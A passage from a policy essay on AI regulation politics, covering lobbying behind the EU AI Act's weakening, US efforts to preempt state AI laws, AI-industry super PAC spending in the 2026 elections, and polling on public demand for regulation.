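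Concern about competitiveness explains better than late standards why legislators weakened the duty to train staff and took machinery out of the Act. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, notes that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry. Germany is a major producer of machinery, and the last dispute in the negotiations was about products rather than chatbots.

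It is doubtful that the changes will make Europe more competitive. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the Commission for relying on simplistic estimates of savings and for not fully assessing the effects of its proposals. It also warns that looser rules may strengthen foreign companies in markets they dominate. Still, politicians can act on a belief about competitiveness even if it is wrong.

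The role of foreign pressure is harder to judge. In November 2025, Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act, while the administration warned that the rules could cause trade tensions. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) says the changes accommodate the demands of industry and the US government at the expense of people's rights. American pressure may well have made the Commission readier to propose a delay, which benefits American companies because they also sell high-risk systems, but it doesn't explain the shape of the final law very well. If it had been decisive, one would expect the biggest concessions to be on general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the leading ones, but those rules survived and the AI Office got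 more power to enforce them.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) makes the strongest case that lobbying was decisive. The two groups, which campaign against corporate influence, compared the Commission's proposals with technology companies' demands and found many close matches. For example, Google wanted developers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, to be able to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, and the final law allows this under strict conditions. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying also rose by a third in two years, from €113 million to €151 million.

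However, the match between what companies demanded and what the Commission proposed does not show that their demands caused the proposal. By the time the Commission proposed a delay, several national governments, small businesses and Draghi had also asked for one. The spending figure covers all EU digital policy, including rules on data protection and online platforms, so it can't show how much companies spent on the AI Act. Companies also lost on some points after the Commission had agreed with them. For example, the Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even if it belongs to a high-risk category, but the provider must then register it in a public database. The Commission proposed scrapping this requirement, as DigitalEurope had asked, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form.

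Opponents of SB 1047 only had to persuade one governor, while opponents of the AI Act needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and the support of most national governments. They probably could not have got all three through lobbying alone. The late standards gave politicians who already wanted lighter regulation a respectable reason to delay the rules, and those who supported the Act a reason not to resist.

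### Did passing the Act create its opponents?

Companies had lobbied against the AI Act while it was still a draft, so its passage does not seem to have created its first opponents. But the opposition broadened afterwards. Until the summer of 2025, most of the lobbying against the Act came from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The July letter added companies from many other industries, including a bank, an airline, a supermarket chain and a sugar producer.

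The law's scope helps explain this because the AI Act, unlike SB 1047, imposes costs on companies in many industries. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers has duties under the Act even if it has never trained a model. Many of these companies may have paid little attention to the draft and noticed the costs only when the deadline approached. American executives in the 1970s were similarly late to organize.

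Much of the pressure would probably have existed without the Act. The EU was loosening its rules on farming, chemicals and corporate sustainability at the same time, so a victory for AI regulation can't have started the campaign for simplification. Vance's criticism followed a change of government in Washington. The Act's opponents also had more allies than before. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted one meeting between Meta and far-right members of the previous European Parliament and, by January 2026, 38 with far-right members of the Parliament elected in 2024. These changes made it easier to weaken a law that companies had disliked from the start.

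The Act did determine what its opponents asked for. Before 2024 they could ask for a different law. After it passed, the executives who signed the July letter professed support for "trustworthy, human-centric AI" and asked only for time and simpler rules. A delay is easier to grant than a repeal because politicians can agree to it without admitting they were wrong to pass the law.

Voters do not appear to have driven the change. The executives' letter and the preamble to the amendments both discuss the burden on companies, and the preamble refers to consultations with "stakeholders", but neither appeals to public opinion. The sequence of events can't show whether the European public had also become less supportive of AI regulation. That would take survey questions repeated before and after 2024. But legislators who believed that voters were tired of AI rules would have had little reason to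 add the nudifier ban to a bill meant to reduce regulation. The ban looks more like the effect of an alarming event, which can raise demand for one kind of rule while other rules are being relaxed.

### A retreat or a cosmetic change?

Critics disagree about whether the amendments went too far or not far enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. EDRi's letter treats any delay as part of a wider attack on hard-won rights, and Liberties calls the postponement a step backwards.

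Both have a point. Raposo is right that most of the high-risk requirements will be the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. But for sixteen months, people unfairly rejected by a hiring program will have less protection than the Act promised. This seems to contradict the preamble's assurance that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection.

Some effects of the delay will also outlast it. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The amendments confirm that if a company has sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to launch the program before August 2026. The exemption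 may matter less for software that companies update often, but those companies will have a reason to argue that their updates are not significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Even so, the Act's supporters have kept most of the new rules they won in 2024. The original bans remain in force, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026.

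The high-risk rules are less secure. Opponents have shown they can move a deadline the Commission had called legally binding, and the standards that justified the first delay are still mostly unfinished. The preamble calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid a second delay. If they are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for postponement in 2027.

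## Are the campaigns to override state AI laws a reaction to state victories?

Opponents of the EU AI Act had to persuade the institutions that had passed it, but American companies that dislike a state's AI law can also ask Congress to override it. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, and technology investors have spent heavily on elections with a similar aim. As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden any state AI law.

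### Why go to Washington?

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so strict rules in one large state can affect what the developer does everywhere. To avoid such rules, companies have to defeat them in every state that considers them. Suppose ten states take up a tough AI bill, and companies have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The companies also have to pay for ten campaigns, and legislators can bring the bills back the next year. One act of Congress overriding state AI laws would block such rules in all fifty states.

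Zald and others expect the losing side to change arenas, as opponents of state AI laws have done by turning to Congress, but it is hard to win there. A bill usually needs votes from 60 of the 100 senators, and it can be blocked at many stages. Those obstacles protected the Affordable Care Act from repeal, and they also protect state AI laws from preemption.

Companies can also want a national rule for ordinary business reasons. California and New York have set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a company would rather have one deadline and one form. The terms a company would accept in exchange for preemption are a clue to its motive. A company that mainly wants uniformity should be willing to accept a strict federal law that replaces the state ones, while one that mainly wants fewer rules should prefer to override the state laws and put little or nothing in their place.

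### From a ban to a bargain

The first attempt to override state AI laws included no federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, because some senators who had backed it, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

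By October, the ban's supporters had signaled plans for a new version, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute. In November, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress did not adopt that language either.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president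 has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order doesn't override any law by itself, but a state might weaken its rules to avoid a lawsuit or keep its grant.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts measures like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the FTC had no such power.

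Meanwhile, two members of the House had begun to offer federal rules for large AI developers in exchange for preemption. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required the largest developers to disclose more about their models, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These developers would have faced audits twice a year.

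In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would block new state duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for what their own agencies buy. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the federal government could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

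Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New duties for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
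| Budget bill, May 2025 | States could not enforce most of them for ten years | None | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Disclosure, incident reports and audits twice a year | The same sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
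| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties for developers in three areas | Rules in those areas, plus federal power to restrict a dangerous model | In committee |
| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | More protective laws survive | Builds on the FRONTIER Act | Awaiting the new Congress |

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, where the leading bill is the one Trahan wants to rewrite. But Trump will still be president, and his administration has asked for something much lighter.

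A floor would also be hard to apply. If a state law had a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but smaller fines, somebody would have to decide whether it was "more protective". Companies that want a single national rule would get little from a floor, since any state could still go beyond it. The trade association CCIA is still arguing for one rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), after technology companies lost in the Senate and in Connecticut.

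### Did federal pressure change state laws?

Colorado is the state most likely to have given way under pressure. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged its 2024 AI Act in court. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a milder law that mainly requires giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

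The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but some weakening of the law was likely anyway. Before Trump signed his order, Polis had already voiced doubts about the law when signing the original version, and Colorado had postponed its effective date in 2025.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia wrote a transparency bill for frontier AI. The White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat a sitting senator.

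Federal pressure did not stop other states whose leaders had decided to act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois lawmakers passed a transparency bill for the largest models in May 2026. The pressure seems to have worked best where a bill had not yet passed or a law already had doubters in its own state.

### Who paid for the election campaigns?

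Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

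Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished a few candidates who favored regulation, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties, as Sledge explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). An investor who had watched Fairshake succeed could have wanted a similar super PAC for AI even if no state had passed an AI law.

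Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It supports tighter regulation, and much of its backing comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. The company said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI regulation, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). By the election Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million but barred it from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs, and some of the company's researchers also contributed.

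Groups that favor AI regulation spent more on candidates than groups that oppose it. Gage's guide *The AI Factions* (2026) counts $72.3 million in federal election spending by AI super PACs as of November 6, with about $44.4 million from groups that favor regulation and $27.9 million from those that oppose it. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million, as Sataua reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

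These figures are far below what Leading the Future said it had raised, and the network finished with only a little over $20 million in the bank, too little to explain the difference. Some of the rest may be pledges, and some may have gone to efforts that these counts leave out, such as a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

Both campaigns relied on a few very large donors from the AI industry, so both count as elite-led under the campaign finance test from the Iowa case. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, paid for much of the campaign in favor of regulation, so the conflict is not simply between AI companies and a safety movement.

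The advertisements didn't always mention AI. In Texas, a committee in the Leading the Future network spent about $372,000 promoting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but the ad had not presented AI regulation to voters as an issue.

### Did attacking Alex Bores backfire?

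The largest fight was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's slightly lower count of the two networks' combined spending on Bores is $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their primary spending that year.

Bores lost, but it is unclear whether the attacks caused his defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that favors AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the reaction to the attacks lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

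A March poll gives this some support. It put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of his nearest rival, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By then, Leading the Future had spent about $1.95 million on ads against him, while one of the groups supporting him had spent about $600,000. His rise therefore came before most of the money in his favor. But Public First Action commissioned the poll, and candidates often become better known during a campaign whether or not anyone attacks them.

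Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's best-known sponsor, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. The spending did keep Bores out of Congress, which may matter if he would have worked harder on the issue than Lasher will.

The spending may also have been aimed at other politicians. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) pointed out that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to candidates considering a position on it. Wind power's opponents managed to create this kind of fear among politicians in Ontario. But by September lawmakers were expressing a broader willingness to regulate AI, as McDaniel reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). If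 the message had worked, they should have become more careful after June. Fiefia had made the industry's political money an issue in his own campaign in Utah, and he won.

Some legislators may still have quietly dropped AI bills, but the people running these campaigns seem to have doubted their value. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand in late October but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

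### What did the November results show?

Super PACs often quote the share of their candidates who won, but they can inflate this number by backing favorites, and only close races give much evidence of what their money did. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

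The table shows the AI networks' main spending in some of those races, using figures from Sataua and from White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Candidate helped | Network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
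| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |
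| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Leading the Future did badly, but a candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the money. The Democrat won every race that had one. (In Nebraska, Ricketts faced an independent.) In Florida, the network that wants light regulation beat the one that wants more regulation because it had backed the Democrat. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost.

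The same problem affects the best record of the year, which belongs to two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. They tried to make AI money a liability for the candidates who benefited from it, and Gage finds that all 11 of their targets lost, counting each group's targets separately. But most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results, since more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living.

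South Carolina is the most suggestive case of AI industry spending that hurt its own side. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", an attack she might not have had without the industry's spending. She won a Senate seat in a usually Republican state by more than four points. But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas that year, so Andrews might have won without the attack.

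The industry's money probably achieved very little. It gave the other side a reason to raise money of its own, but whether it did any other harm is less certain.

### Who opposes preemption?

The threat of preemption brought together people who had not worked closely before, including privacy advocates like EPIC, consumer groups, labor unions, organizations worried about catastrophic risks, and some conservatives who distrust large technology companies. Teachers' unions and AI workers both gave to Guardrails Alliance. This coalition is a reaction to the industry's countermobilization. Public First came after Leading the Future and described itself as a response to it, so the industry fairly clearly provoked the opposition in this case.

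The members want different things. Anthropic said the nonprofit it funded opposed federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", which implies that adequate safeguards could make a freeze acceptable. Groups that care mainly about discrimination or children's safety have less reason to accept a freeze on those terms, because rules about catastrophic risks would do little to address either problem.

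The June draft angered most of the coalition anyway. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away existing protections for children, civil rights and consumers.

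That last charge may have been too strong. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which quotes Haworth, reports that the draft would not have overridden the Illinois bill on the largest models. But AI can change a lot in three years, and a freeze of that length would have stopped states from responding to new problems.

The FRONTIER Act could divide this coalition more easily than the June draft did. It would not override state protections for minors or generally applicable state laws, which removes much of Haworth's complaint. It also gives safety groups federal audits that neither California nor New York requires. If it passed in that form, it would mainly hurt states that wanted to write their own rules on catastrophic risk.

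Even the super PACs are closer together than their advertisements suggest. Both networks support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. After Bores lost, a founder of Leading the Future said the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". But supporting guardrails in general is easy, and a better test would be whether the network would accept mandatory audits in exchange for preemption.

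### Did state victories cause the campaign?

The timing is evidence against the simplest version of this claim, that state victories prompted the campaigns. Opponents of SB 1047 were already asking for federal rules in 2024. The House passed its ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, before SB 53 or the RAISE Act had passed. If anything, the safety movement had just lost to the industry in California.

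But others besides the movement were active in the states. Colorado had passed its AI Act, other states had passed laws on subjects such as deepfakes, and legislators were proposing many more. The ban would have covered most of these laws and proposals. The campaign for it resembles the anticipatory countermobilization that Dorf and Tarrow found among opponents of same-sex marriage.

The campaign to override state AI laws grew after the movement's first real successes. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Leading the Future launched in August. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September, and Trump signed his executive order ten weeks later. But the Senate had rejected the proposed ban on state laws on July 1, and its supporters would have needed a new plan even if New York and California had done nothing.

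Other causes would have produced much of this growth without any state laws. Trump's return to office gave the industry an ally who could act without Congress. AI companies and their investors had also become far richer, and the crypto industry had shown them how to use a super PAC. The state laws seem to have mattered most in the campaign's choice of targets. Leading the Future opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act, and the FTC's proposed statement used Colorado's law as its example.

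The business explanation is partly right, but it overlaps with the backlash explanation. Companies face a patchwork of laws only if several states regulate, so each state victory also strengthens the commercial case for a national rule. A wish for uniformity also can't explain everything the campaign asked for. The 2025 ban would have made the law uniform mostly by leaving no rules in place, and the White House wanted the national standard to be as light as possible. At least some of the campaign's supporters wanted fewer rules, even if they argued for a single set.

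### Did the opposition bring concessions?

The proposals changed a great deal in eighteen months. The first would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years and imposed no duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act would block a few kinds of new state rules in return for duties on developers that are in some ways heavier than the ones they had fought in the states. For each day that a company ignored an emergency order, it could be fined ten times the maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

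An industry that went to Washington to escape state regulation could therefore end up with stricter federal regulation. It could also get preemption without most of the duties, since companies have been good at removing audits and penalties late in the process, as they did in New York. None of the federal proposals has passed either chamber since the Senate rejected the ban.

The coalition deserves some credit for the change. The 99–1 vote showed that a ban with nothing in return could not pass, and the sponsors narrowed their bill within seven weeks of the angry response to the June draft. But any bill that needs 60 Senate votes needs some from Democrats, and most of them wouldn't vote for preemption alone even if no one lobbied them. Trahan published the plan to protect stronger state laws sixteen days after the midterms, so the voters who gave Democrats the House probably did more for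 it than any advocacy group.

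## Has the public turned against AI regulation?

Companies, investors and politicians led the opposition to SB 1047, the EU AI Act and state AI laws, while most voters took no part. The movement would be in much more trouble if the public also decided that regulation had gone too far, but American polls don't show that so far. Large majorities want more AI regulation, and the voters who revolted in 2026 were opposing data centers.

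### What the thermostat predicts

Few binding rules apply to American AI developers, so the thermostatic model predicts high demand for more. Suppose regulation stands at 10 on an imaginary scale and the typical voter wants 60, a relative preference of +50. A disclosure law like California's SB 53 might raise the level to 15, which would lower the relative preference to +45. Lawmakers would have to pass many more laws of that size before the typical voter wanted less regulation.

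The preferred level can change too. A serious accident or a model with an alarming new ability might raise it to 80, while evidence that AI was safer than people feared would lower it.

Ordinary polls miss much of this movement. They measure the share of people who say there is too little regulation, and someone who wants a level of 60 will say so whether the current level is 10 or 15. The new law changes the answers only of people who wanted a level between 10 and 15. If they are 3% of the public, the share falls by three points, about the margin of error of a typical poll. An accident that raised the preferred level from 60 to 80 among people already asking for more regulation would not change the share. A flat line in these polls is therefore compatible with the thermostat, but a steep fall would be a warning.

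### What Americans have told pollsters

The best repeated question comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center on two surveys four months apart. The center surveyed 1,330 adults the first time and 1,320 the second, nearly all of them the same people. Quinnipiac University (2026) also asked an identical question twice, eleven months apart.

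YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked each of 1,116 adult citizens about 25 industries chosen at random from 45, so only about 620 would have been asked about AI. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favors regulation, gives YouGov's figure for 2024.

| Pollster | Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | February–March 2026: 65% too little, 8% too much | June–July 2026: 68% too little, 8% too much |
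| Quinnipiac University | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | April 2025: 69% no, 15% yes | March 2026: 74% no, 13% yes |
| YouGov | Should the AI industry be more or less regulated? | September 2024: 72% more | March 2026: 79% more, 5% less |

All three series rose slightly. Annenberg's change is not statistically significant, and Quinnipiac's five-point rise is close to what chance could produce between two polls of about a thousand people each. YouGov may have worded its question differently in 2024. The polls are not strong evidence that demand for regulation is growing, but a large fall is very unlikely.

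YouGov's question also gives some idea of how big the gap is, because it separates "much more" regulation from "somewhat more". For AI, 59 percent chose "much more", compared with 44 percent for cryptocurrency and 35 percent for tobacco.

Pew Research Center polls appear to show a fall in the share of respondents who worry that AI regulation will not go far enough. In 2023, 67 percent had this worry about generative AI, which produces text and images, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 adults a similar question about AI in general, and about six in ten had the same worry, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

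The fall in the share of adults worried about too little regulation probably comes from a change in how Pew asked the question. McClain and colleagues report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 16 percent of adults said they were unsure in 2024. In 2023, the shares worried about too little and too much regulation added up to nearly 100 percent, which suggests that few people could or did choose "unsure". Among people who took a side in 2024, about 70 percent worried about too little regulation, slightly more than the year before.

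Most of these questions don't mention the possible downsides of regulation. Gallup included one in 2025, when it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Eighty percent of adults said it should, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Because the question spells out both options, repeating it after a major law passed would be a good way to tell whether the public was satisfied or had become hostile to regulation.

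In Annenberg's first survey, 52 percent of adults said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, only 15 percent said the states should, and the rest were unsure. The case that industry and other opponents of state AI laws make for a single national rulebook therefore has some public sympathy. But most of the same people said the government had done too little, so they probably did not mean a federal law that blocks state rules without replacing them.

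### Has AI itself raised the amount people want?

Worry about AI could serve as a proxy for how much regulation people want, much as dislike of Russia did for how much defense spending they wanted. Pew has measured this worry for longer than anyone in the table has measured demand for regulation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

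The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The jump came as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, was spreading. This is consistent with the idea that new capabilities make people want more regulation, although Pew did not ask about regulation in those earlier surveys.

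Concern has hardly moved since. It was still 52 percent when the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026. Yet Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that the share of adults who use ChatGPT had risen from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent. More capable models have evidently not caused a new jump in this series each year. But Pew's question may be too coarse to register one, since people who are already more concerned than excited can't give a stronger answer.

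Other surveys did find a change. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Gallup (2026), in a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after improving for two years, especially among young adults. But Annenberg's respondents were no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country in the summer of 2026 than in the spring. The public probably wants more regulation than it did in 2025, but no one can estimate how much more from these surveys.

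All of them ended by late July 2026, so they cannot register the effect of anything that happened later in the year.

### Did a new law or a new president change anything?

Between Quinnipiac's two polls, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. More people said in the second poll than in the first that the government was not doing enough, which suggests that the laws had not satisfied the public.

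This is a weak test because the laws apply to a few companies and most Americans live in neither state. In the same eleven months, the House passed a ban on enforcing most state AI laws and President Trump signed an order against them, so people following the news would have seen policy move in both directions. A better test would compare Californians with people in similar states before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

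The EU would be an even better place to look for a thermostatic response, because it has many more AI rules. If Europeans and Americans want about the same total amount of regulation, a smaller share of Europeans should be asking for more.

It is also hard to tell how the change of president in January 2025 affected opinion on regulation, because Pew's 2024 poll came before it and the Annenberg polls, which came after, asked different questions. Pew has repeated a related question, about how much confidence people have in the government to regulate AI effectively. The share with little or none rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in February 2026. The overall rise was small because the parties moved in opposite directions. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that that share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans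 and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats.

People seem to trust the government more with AI when their own party runs it, but that doesn't mean they want less regulation. A Republican may trust Trump to write good AI rules and still want more of them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

Democrats were also growing more worried about AI before Trump returned to office. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Joe Biden was president, and to 51 percent in 2025.

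### Is AI a party issue yet?

AI regulation best fits the nonparty pattern for now, out of the three patterns of opinion (party issues, nonparty issues and cultural shifts). Majorities of both parties want more regulation, and many voters don't associate the issue with either party. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 percent said "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any policy area in the survey.

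A long cultural shift is possible, but one or two years of data can't show it. Generational replacement, which drove part of the shift toward equality, is unlikely to change opinion on AI regulation much because young and old mostly agree. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74 percent of adults under 30 and 70 percent of those 65 and over said the government had done too little.

Democrats and Republicans may already be moving apart on AI regulation. In Pew's 2024 poll, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans worried about too little regulation, a gap of nine points. The gap in Annenberg's summer survey was 22 points, but some of the difference must come from the questions. Pew asked what people feared the government would do, while Annenberg asked them to judge what it had done, which invites Democrats to criticize Trump.

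If Democrats became the party of AI regulation and Republicans consistently opposed it, public demand for more regulation would tend to fall under Democratic presidents, whether or not they signed any AI laws. Demand would then be highest when the president was least willing to regulate. But if opinion on AI regulation behaved like opinion on other business regulation, the drop would be only about three points over two terms, far too little to erase a majority as large as the present one.

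Losing Republican voters would hurt much more. Suppose party leaders persuaded enough of them that the share of Republicans who say "too little" fell from 58 to 30 percent. Republicans make up about 39 percent of Annenberg's sample, so the national figure would drop by 11 points to 57 percent, still a majority. But Republican legislators would have much less reason to vote for an AI law. These voters would be following their leaders, not reacting to policy as the thermostat model describes.

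### When the industry's success provokes opposition

An industry, like a movement, can provoke opposition by succeeding. In 2026, AI companies were building data centers, which house their computers, across the United States, often with public help. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost the state close to $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving data centers billions while schools were closing.

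Annenberg asked people in both surveys whether they would support or oppose new data centers in their area. Opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. The increase was about as large among people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain it. Their views of AI's effect on the country did not worsen over the same period, which suggests that they were reacting to the data centers more than to AI itself.

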